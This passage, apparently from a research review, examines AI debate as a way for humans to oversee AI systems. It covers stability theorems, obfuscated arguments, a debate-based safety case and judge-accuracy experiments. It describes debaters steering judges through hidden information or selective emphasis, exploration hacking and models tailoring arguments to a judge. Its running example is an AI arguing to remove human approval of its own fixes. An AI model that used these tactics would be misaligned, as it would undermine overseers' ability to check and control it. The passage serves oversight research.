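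$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Soundness doesn't require stability. It also doesn't depend on what Alice believes, since it covers every strategy.

In the proof, Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob then responds to it, partly by consulting copies of her. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as the leader and Bob as the follower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Bob's computation grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

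Training may not find the Bob that the proof shows to exist. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run this procedure because finding the truth would take exponential computing power. Real training would instead fit Bob to the judge's verdicts, starting from a model that may share Alice's mistakes.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked, but they could miss a small group of errors. Suppose that 1 in 200 training questions concerns the model's own freedom, and Alice gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Under the theorem, she could still earn 99.5% of the honest reward. Self-serving errors might well be concentrated in this way.

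### Stability, and the 2026 correction

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, for any pattern of mistakes in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

The deployment argument needs all four of its premises. If each is wrong 5% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 20% of the time, so $\rho$ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of dependence with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 60 of 90 studies find it effective, 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is again 4, although the argument has 90 parts.

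The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), while the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the chance that each subclaim is true by itself). An argument must therefore remain stable however the errors in its subclaims overlap. Suppose a conclusion needs two premises, each wrong 10% of the time. The conclusion is wrong 10% of the time if the premises are always wrong together and 20% if they never are, and the corrected test uses the 20%. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

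The uncertainty that protects Bob from obfuscated arguments also lets him defeat some correct ones. In an argument with 60 steps, all true and all necessary, Bob might give each step a probability of 0.98. He would then put the conclusion at about 0.30, and Alice could gain only 0.02 by proving any single step. Bob's probabilities would be almost the same if one step were false and nobody knew which, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both.

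Researchers could admit such arguments by allowing a higher $\rho$, or by having Alice group the steps in fours over three levels. But the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels of four, that is $4^3 = 64$, which is no better than checking all 60 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these rejections as erring on the side of safety. That is right in the deployment case, because rejecting the argument leaves human approval in place. It would be wrong if the debate were about whether to start requiring human approval. The argument for requiring it might then be the long and delicate one, and rejecting that argument would let the system keep acting without approval.

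### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the argument's structure. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the judge decides a single claim.

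If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support a theory, she fails the sensitivity test, because one bad paper would overturn the majority. If she says that two thirds support it, but no majority exists, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a paper she is wrong about.

At each level, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of following an error down, so a single debate with $d$ levels exposes a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so repeating the debate can settle the question. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, it would take about 1,000 debates on average to expose a false answer. Checking every branch of a five-level argument with 99 subclaims per claim would take more than nine billion judgements.

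Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives its guarantee for each question separately, so an Alice who is wrong only about her own autonomy can't offset that error by being right on other questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does, so Bob can use the same method against every Alice.

It also helps that Bob doesn't have to suspect the false premise. In the deployment argument, he would pick each premise a quarter of the time. Even if he agreed with Alice about everything, he would have only about a 1% chance of never sending the fourth premise to the judge in 16 debates.

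The judge then has to recognise the error, because the theorem treats the judge's verdict as the truth. If the engineers look at 3,000 clean fixes and accept that no catastrophe is coming, Alice wins every debate.

The debaters must also agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the answer, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that a person can easily verify this link. But a sincere Alice might be mistaken about the link. She could argue that most kinds of fix have a clean record, so fixes are safe in general. All her subclaims could be true, and the majority could be large enough to pass the sensitivity test, but the conclusion is false if the backup routine alone is dangerous.

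The same paper proves that any protocol that only asks the judge questions and receives answers needs at least about $\rho^d$ human judgements. Using fewer would require some knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict. Research on interactive proofs has gained a lot from using knowledge of how the checking procedure works, but the paper describes it as implausible that those methods would carry over to human judgement.

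### Do the original examples remain unsolved?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first of these two protocols in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the formal work in the comments but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. It's easy to get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so she had always seen the difficulty as completeness, meaning how to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones.

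Jacob Pfau replied that even if she had already understood the problem as one of completeness alone, the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He also asked whether she worried that the proof shows only that a small Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that completeness needs a stability assumption, and that Barnes's original post had discussed this need.

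The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the result achieves, and Barnes seems to be right about the original examples. The honest arguments in her post were long and could tolerate little doubt from the judge at any step, so they would probably fail the stability test. The newer protocol accepts the same class of problems, so her objection applies to it too.

How much this matters depends on how often people can find stable arguments for the questions they care about. Pfau suggested a test in which two debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. He added that it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in this test.

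### The debate safety case and its judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular use. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, on projects that would take a person one or two weeks.

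The developer has to defend four claims: that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that a system playing well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, that this fraction stays small in deployment because training continues, and that the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", so a sincere falsehood counts against the system just as a lie does. They also assume that each remaining error does as much harm as a capable adversary could cause, so the system's motives don't matter. The safety case therefore covers sincere debaters in principle, but whether it does in practice depends on its assumptions about training and the judge.

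For training, it assumes what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't missing out on high reward because it never tries certain arguments. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids an argument so that training won't reinforce it. A sincere model might never try an argument against its own autonomy because it thinks the argument is bad. An exploration guarantee would cover this case too, because it concerns the reward the model misses, whatever the reason. One suggestion is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her and see whether her reward falls. But Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

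The assumption about the judge is harder to satisfy. Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a less laborious way to approximate exploring every argument and counterargument, with a human or a simulated human judging every branch. They assume that this full process would give mostly correct answers. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Irving has warned that systematic bias can make even the full process unsafe, whatever the debate protocol. His example is automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

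Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. A debater that sincerely believes a self-serving argument might block claims that its own autonomy is dangerous, because it would see the engineers' caution as a systematic error.

Prover-estimator debate is also vulnerable to ambiguous words because it has no cross-examination to punish a debater that uses a term in different senses in different subclaims. Alice could call a fix "safe" in one premise because it passed its tests, and in another because it can't destroy data, without noticing the change in meaning.

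### When the last step is a value judgement

The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements, but the deployment question contains one, namely how much risk of ruin the company will accept.

Suppose the last claim in a prover-estimator debate is that a system with this record deserves to deploy its own fixes. Bob does best by predicting the judge's verdict. Later evidence may show that a judge was wrong about a factual claim, but there may be nothing beyond the verdict to check this claim against. If judges agree with it 80% of the time and the answer depends on it alone, Bob learns to say 0.80. Alice can't improve on that figure, and her starting reward is on average four times as large for answering yes as for answering no. The debaters have then learned how the judges feel about AI autonomy. Judges who distrusted AI systems would push the answer toward no, without paying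 any more attention to the actual risk.

A company can reduce this problem by settling the value judgement in advance. It could decide to drop approval only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.8 in 10,000 per fix (the break-even figure from the earlier example) or some stricter limit. The debaters would then argue only about whether the chance is that low. The forecast would still be difficult, but later evidence could confirm or contradict the judge's verdict.

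The deployment question is also hard to reconcile with the safety case's requirement that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Ending approval is a single decision, but it increases the damage that every later decision can do. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar danger. In their setup, a second copy of the system advises researchers, and they write that a separate argument would have to address the risk that this copy persuades researchers to give it more powers. They leave that argument for later and conclude that the overall case isn't strong with current techniques.

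### Winning with the truth while pursuing something else

Even when a debate ends in the correct verdict, the winning debater may have had several correct arguments to choose from. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study debaters that use this choice to pursue a second objective. In their example, a debater can truthfully establish that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

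In a version of doubly-efficient debate that involves chance, one debater, Alice, can provably pass hidden information to the judge. She states a probability for each step of a computation, and her opponent, Bob, stops the debate if her figure is too far from his own estimate. Both estimate by sampling, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice shifts each figure slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact she wants to convey. If the shift $\Delta$ is small enough, it barely changes her chance of winning. Over $T$ steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until the judge has a substantial share of the hidden information. If Alice halves the shift, she needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

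Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge the average difference over a window of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long window, leaving any steady shift. For a true claim, Alice wins at least 3 times in 5 if she doesn't shift her figures, and at most 1 time in 150 if her shift is large enough for the window to detect. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more work. Under their bounds, the window must be longer than 256 steps to guarantee catching any of the shifts that the single-step check is guaranteed to tolerate.

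These results are about a mathematical model. They measure how much information reaches the judge, not whether the judge notices it or changes any opinion because of it. But the measure doesn't depend on the debater's intentions, as another of their examples shows. A program searches a list for marked entries, any of which is a correct answer, and returns the first one it finds. If three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list, the program returns one from that half three times out of four. Its answer therefore carries information about where the other marked entries are, although nobody designed it to.

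A sincere debater could influence its judges in a similar way through what it emphasises. Suppose the payments company uses debate to check individual fixes, and the system wins nearly every time with accurate arguments. In each debate it also truthfully mentions how many hours the last fix waited for approval, because it thinks the delay matters. After several hundred debates, the engineers may come to see approval mainly as a source of delay, even though no debate was about approval and every verdict was correct. Bob has no false statement to refute. The window check wouldn't help either, because it compares Alice's probabilities with sampled values, and there is no sampled value for how often a debater should mention a delay.

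## Experiments on questions with known answers

The guarantees in the previous section depend on an opponent that training may not produce and a judge whose verdicts are right. Experiments use real people or models in both roles. Researchers take questions with an answer key, run a debate before a judge who hasn't seen the key, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. In most experiments, the researchers told one debater to defend the wrong answer. In a few, a model defended a wrong answer because it had made a mistake, and those experiments are more informative about sincere debaters.

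### People assigned to the wrong side

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters. The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotations from the story. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

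The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. Half the consultants had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in place of the human experts.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
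| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point gap between the human formats is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy several months after the debates began and the pool of debaters changed over that time. The two GPT-4 results don't differ significantly from each other or from the human ones.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

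The people defending wrong answers were much closer to liars than to sincere debaters, because they could read the story. The researchers had also kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly, so a careful reader would rarely have believed the wrong answer. When participants rated the answer key after each debate, they judged the marked answer more wrong than right in about 3% of ratings and arguable in another 10%. In those debates, the person defending the "wrong" answer may have been sincere, but the marked answer is in doubt.

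Sincere consultants might have done better or worse than these. Judges questioning GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that it lied badly enough for judges to notice. A model that had sincerely misread the story wouldn't have been lying, so judges wouldn't have had that clue. But the human consultants succeeded largely by withholding passages, and someone who doesn't realise that a passage is damaging has no reason to withhold it when the judge asks.

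Some debaters arguing for the correct answer made sincere mistakes. In at least one debate, the honest debater misread part of the story and the judge voted for the wrong answer. The researchers hadn't told judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious one. As the researchers point out, a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied, so this practice can also penalise an honest mistake.

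### Why obfuscated arguments were rare

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, unlike Barnes and colleagues in their physics debates.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A dispute about a story soon comes down to a passage that the judge can read. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the text. If a debater invents a motive for a character, the opponent can search the story for a sentence that contradicts it. The physics debates had no text to quote. Barnes and her colleagues were also looking for the limits of optimal play, so they had a reason to keep working on a dishonest strategy after finding one.

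Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. They add that transcripts can't settle this, since someone would have to invent the missing strategy and guess whether the judge would fall for it. Their result is therefore evidence against skilled debaters stumbling into obfuscation when they have a text to quote, but little can be inferred from it about debaters trained on millions of debates.

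### Models assigned to the wrong side

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories, mainly with language models as debaters and with both models and people as judges. Quanta Magazine reports that the judge models were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been trained in persuasion, and 54% of the time without debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play on a similar reading task. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

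In both studies the debaters could read the text and the judge could not, so a debater arguing for the wrong answer usually had access to the evidence against it. Much of the benefit may have come from the quotes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan's judges did better with the verified quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. The quotes should still help when a debater sincerely believes the wrong answer, provided someone finds the right passage.

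Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely, with 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the debaters and consultants, and four models of varying strength judged them. On the reading tasks, all but the weakest judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, and more accurate still when they read the article themselves.

Debate still beat consultancy on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The researchers examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, even though the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

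These comparisons may overstate how well debate would work against a debater who sincerely believes a false answer. Michael's and Kenton's teams both note that developers had trained the models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending answers they knew to be wrong. Honesty training wouldn't weaken a model's defense of a wrong answer it believed in this way.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline when researchers assign the sides. In experiments by Michael, Khan and Kenton, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted such a consultant would be right only 50% of the time. In ordinary use, a person asks one model a question and decides whether to accept its answer, and the model usually defends the answer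 it thinks is right.

### When the model picks the wrong answer itself

Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting the AI system choose which answer to argue for, while training it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested this format without the training. They also tested open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, picks an answer and the other must oppose it.

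The researchers reused existing transcripts for both formats instead of running new sessions. They asked Gemini each question outside the debate and treated its reply as its choice. They then selected the consultancies in which the consultant had argued for that answer, and in each debate they labelled the debater on that side the protagonist. Gemini chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions where the judge saw the same material, and 71% of the questions with images. The evidence on wrong choices therefore comes from only about 46, 102 and 37 questions respectively.

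Without an opponent, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent, the judge followed wrong choices much less often. It also followed right choices somewhat less often. Kenton and colleagues show these rates in a plot, but invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right:

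| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right choice | 90% | 80% |
| Judge accepts a wrong choice | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 16 | 14.4 | 8 |
| Overall judge accuracy | 77% | 75% |

In this example, debate gives slightly lower overall accuracy but nearly halves the number of mistakes that get through. It would also be better for training, because the protagonist earns less when it is wrong. The consultant earns the same average reward for wrong answers as for right ones, so it has no reason to correct itself. In the actual results, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

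Roger wasn't surprised that a mistaken consultant convinces the judge. In a comment on the forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, "not a way to figure out what is true", so it wouldn't catch the model's mistakes. His comment also led the researchers to find a bug in their code, which had used the judge model's own answer to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. They corrected the plots.

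Roger said he would most like to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be convincing and lets it choose which answer to defend. The consultant might learn to argue for the answer it believes, or for whichever answer is easier to defend, even if it thinks that answer is wrong. In the second case, training would gradually make a sincere consultant dishonest. Kenton's experiment couldn't test this because the researchers didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts.

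### How close a wrong choice is to a sincere belief

The wrong choices in Kenton's experiment are better evidence about sincere error than assigned falsehoods are, but the models still argued as advocates. The transcripts came from sessions in which the prompt assigned the answer. The consultant's prompt said that winning the game was the main objective, "not absolute honesty", and told the model to remind itself in its private reasoning not to concede, so a model that noticed its mistake halfway through was still under instructions to continue.

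A single answer outside the debate is also weak evidence of belief, because Gemini may have guessed on a very hard physics question with two options. Carro and colleagues repeated and reworded their questions to rule out guessing.

Judges were less accurate when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it would have chosen than when it argued for one the researchers had assigned regardless of its view. That could mean models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Kenton and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average for the judge too. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have two equally capable models defend the same wrong answer to the same question, with only one of the models believing it.

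The opponent in these debates was the same model as the protagonist, so when the protagonist was wrong, the opponent would probably have given the same wrong answer if asked. The rules made it defend the correct answer anyway. The judge still did much better than with no opponent, even though the opponent was in effect arguing insincerely against a protagonist who believed its wrong answer.

This partly answers a worry from the analysis of obfuscated arguments, that an opponent who shares the error will have no objection to raise. If the rules require it to disagree, it may find a good objection it wouldn't have looked for otherwise. In the deployment debate, a model that also thinks approval is unnecessary might still point out that 3,000 fixes are too few if its job were to defend approval.

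Forced disagreement was especially helpful here because each question had only two options, so an opponent of the wrong answer was assigned the right one. But it also requires the opponent to attack correct claims, which is probably one reason judges accepted fewer of the protagonist's right answers.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced disagreement. Their protocol works as follows:

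1. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem.
2. A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches. Within a round, neither sees what the other is writing, and neither may switch sides.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

Nobody tells the proposer to write a wrong solution, so every wrong solution is the model's own mistake. In the comparison format, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a computer can mark all of them.

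Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 41%.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks for itself (consultancy / debate) |
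|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

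The critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The critic might give an input that makes a program fail, or show that the proposed rule for a logic puzzle doesn't fit the final grid, and the judge can check either one directly.

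In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less when it had a critic. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself fell from 82% to 31% (last column of the table). Elasky and colleagues write that these judges summarised the critic's view as testimony when they should have verified it. They caution that five pairings are too few for a general rule, and that the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

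### Slips and convictions

The debater models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60–74% of the problems alone but correctly judged 76–91% of solutions. A copy of a model can therefore often spot that model's mistakes, which helps when both sides of a debate are the same model.

It also suggests that many of the mistakes weren't stable enough to count as beliefs. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 30 are wrong. A copy of the model then checks all 100 with 85% accuracy, so it misjudges 15. Elasky and colleagues found that critics' errors were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so suppose 12 of the 15 are wrong solutions that the copy approves. The copy then catches the other 18 wrong solutions.

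The 18 were slips, since the same model rejected them when asked to check. The 12 are closer to convictions, because the model endorsed them in both roles. In this example, the critic helps only with the slips. On the other 12, the proposer and critic agree, which may leave the judge worse off than hearing the proposer alone. In the pairings that benefited, judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so they seem to have adopted its errors along with its insights.

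More argument didn't help with either kind of mistake. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges who read only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues similarly found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. In the programming tasks, a second consultant wasn't a substitute for the critic, because it added more advocacy but no independent check. Training might teach models to use later rounds better, but neither team trained its debaters.

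### Questions in which the debater has no stake

Apart from winning the debate, the debater had nothing to gain from arguing for one answer over another in these experiments. A character's motive in a science fiction story or the solution to a logic puzzle doesn't affect how much freedom the model will have. The experiments therefore measure how well debate exposes ordinary mistakes, and an opponent might be more or less likely to share a self-serving one.

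Suppose a model makes a mistake on 30% of attempts at a programming task, independently each time. If the proposer makes a mistake, a copy acting as critic and solving the same task will still get it right 70% of the time. But if training has given the model a mistaken view of its own reliability, every copy starts with that view, and the critic would also get more freedom if the view were accepted. The critic might then be wrong in 95% of the cases where the proposer is. A critic required to disagree could still raise an objection, but one allowed to agree would nearly always agree.

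Another difference is that the experiments use questions whose answers researchers already know, because they need those answers to measure accuracy. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that a computer can mark. One of the payments system's fixes resembles these tasks because a critic can show the input that breaks it and an engineer can run the test. The proposal to stop having engineers approve fixes rests on a forecast and has no such test.

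## Experiments that measure what the debater believes

In the experiments described so far, researchers either told a debater which side to take or inferred its belief from a single answer. Carro and colleagues, who presented their work at a 2025 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, measured debaters' beliefs before running the debates. Their study is the most direct evidence yet on whether a debater is more convincing when it believes its own claim.

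The experiment started with 300 questions that have no answer key. Most describe a moral choice, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty are about contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

Four models answered the questions: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers checked each belief by repeating and rewording the question, and dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer. Fewer than half of the questions remained (145), so a single answer is weak evidence of belief. Some of the remaining questions have answers that hardly anyone would dispute, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

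The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw what the other was writing in the current round. Every pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question. Sequential debates, in which the second debater read the first one's argument before replying, gave 12 verdicts per question, and consultancy gave eight.

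### Choosing the side the judge would like

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, the researchers let a model choose its side. They also gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's beliefs. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, they told it that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

All four models often switched to the side that this judge would prefer, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. The difference was significant in both formats (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models in debate.

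This is a problem for open debate, in which a model picks the answer it will defend, because the model may base its choice more on the audience than on what it believes. If a model knew that the payments company's engineers were tired of approving fixes, it might argue for unreviewed deployment without believing its own argument.

However, the researchers told the actual judge, Haiku, to stay objective and gave it no character to play. A neutral judge therefore evaluated any argument that a debater had tailored to a vindictive one.

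### Who won

Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In simultaneous debates o3 scored 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini predicted that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and o3 won 80%.

The researchers then treated each model as two players, one arguing for what it believed and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for what they believed. In sequential debates, Claude did about as well as o3 when both argued for their own views, but fell behind overall because it did so much worse when arguing against them. The advantage also appeared in consultancy, whether the consultant chose its side or was assigned one. The significance tests reported for the ratings compare the four models with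 one another and don't test the difference between arguing for a belief and arguing against it.

Speaking second was a large advantage in sequential debates, where the second speaker can answer everything its opponent says and its own last statement goes unanswered. Each pair of models had 290 of these debates, so a fair judge would have picked the second speaker about 145 times, and seldom more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than that.

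The quality of the arguments followed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to find the argument against the debater's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories, which may look like quality, but they doubt how far this idea about people applies to AI systems.

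### Does this support the refutation claim?

The findings of Carro and colleagues show, at most, that debaters win more often when arguing for a position they hold than for one they don't. In a debate between a liar and an opponent who knows the truth, this would help the opponent. But none of the questions had a correct answer, so the advantage comes from believing the position, and a debater who sincerely believed something false would have it too.

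When both debaters are copies of one model, the advantage of believing one's own case could help the false side. Suppose the model sincerely but wrongly believes that unreviewed deployment is safe. The copy defending the approval rule would then have to argue against its own belief, while its opponent would not. If the opponent's advantage were equal to 70 Elo points, the false side would win about 60% of debates that would otherwise be even.

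The findings may not show even that belief makes a debater more persuasive, because Haiku tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that went to the more popular side. This share can't fall below half, and with only a few verdicts it would be well above half even if the judge flipped a coin:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more popular side | Expected from coin flips |
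|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In consultancy, the consultants argued for each side in turn, so a judge who simply accepted what it heard would have split its verdicts evenly. The verdicts were uneven, and Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions.

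Having every model argue both sides makes the overall ratings fair, but it doesn't fix the comparison between arguing for a belief and arguing against it. A model believes only one side of each question, so comparing its results by belief also compares the two sides. If the judge already prefers the side that the models believe, that preference alone will make models win more often when they argue for their beliefs.

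The effect could be large. Suppose all four debaters hold the same view on every question, the judge leans towards that view on 80% of questions, and the side the judge leans towards wins 85% of the time. The believed side then wins 71% of debates ($0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15$), an advantage of about 155 Elo points, even though belief has no effect on how well anyone argues in this example.

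The quality ratings fit this explanation. If believing a claim made a debater argue better, its arguments for that claim should have been rated higher, but GPT-5-chat mostly favored its arguments for claims it didn't believe. An easy case may need less argument than a hard one. This is only weak evidence, because the two judges were different models doing different tasks. The judge's consistency may also not be due to prejudice, since one side may have had better arguments available. Either way, the debater would have won because of the side it was on.

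### The missing control

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare a believer and a non-believer of equal skill arguing for the same side of the same question, against the same opponent and before the same judge. They could do part of this with the existing debates by looking only at questions on which the four models disagree. If o3 believes that the scientist should quit and Claude doesn't, researchers could compare each model's success when arguing for quitting with its usual success. There may not be many such questions among the 145.

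Asking the judge for its view before the debate would also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) added this step, using factual questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the human judges began with a false general view of the subject. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 79.0% wasn't statistically significant.

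In the 2026 experiment, the before-and-after comparison shows that the debates changed people's minds, mostly for the better. But the researchers assigned the sides to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and didn't measure what the model believed. The 2025 experiment measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's.

### Honest and wrong

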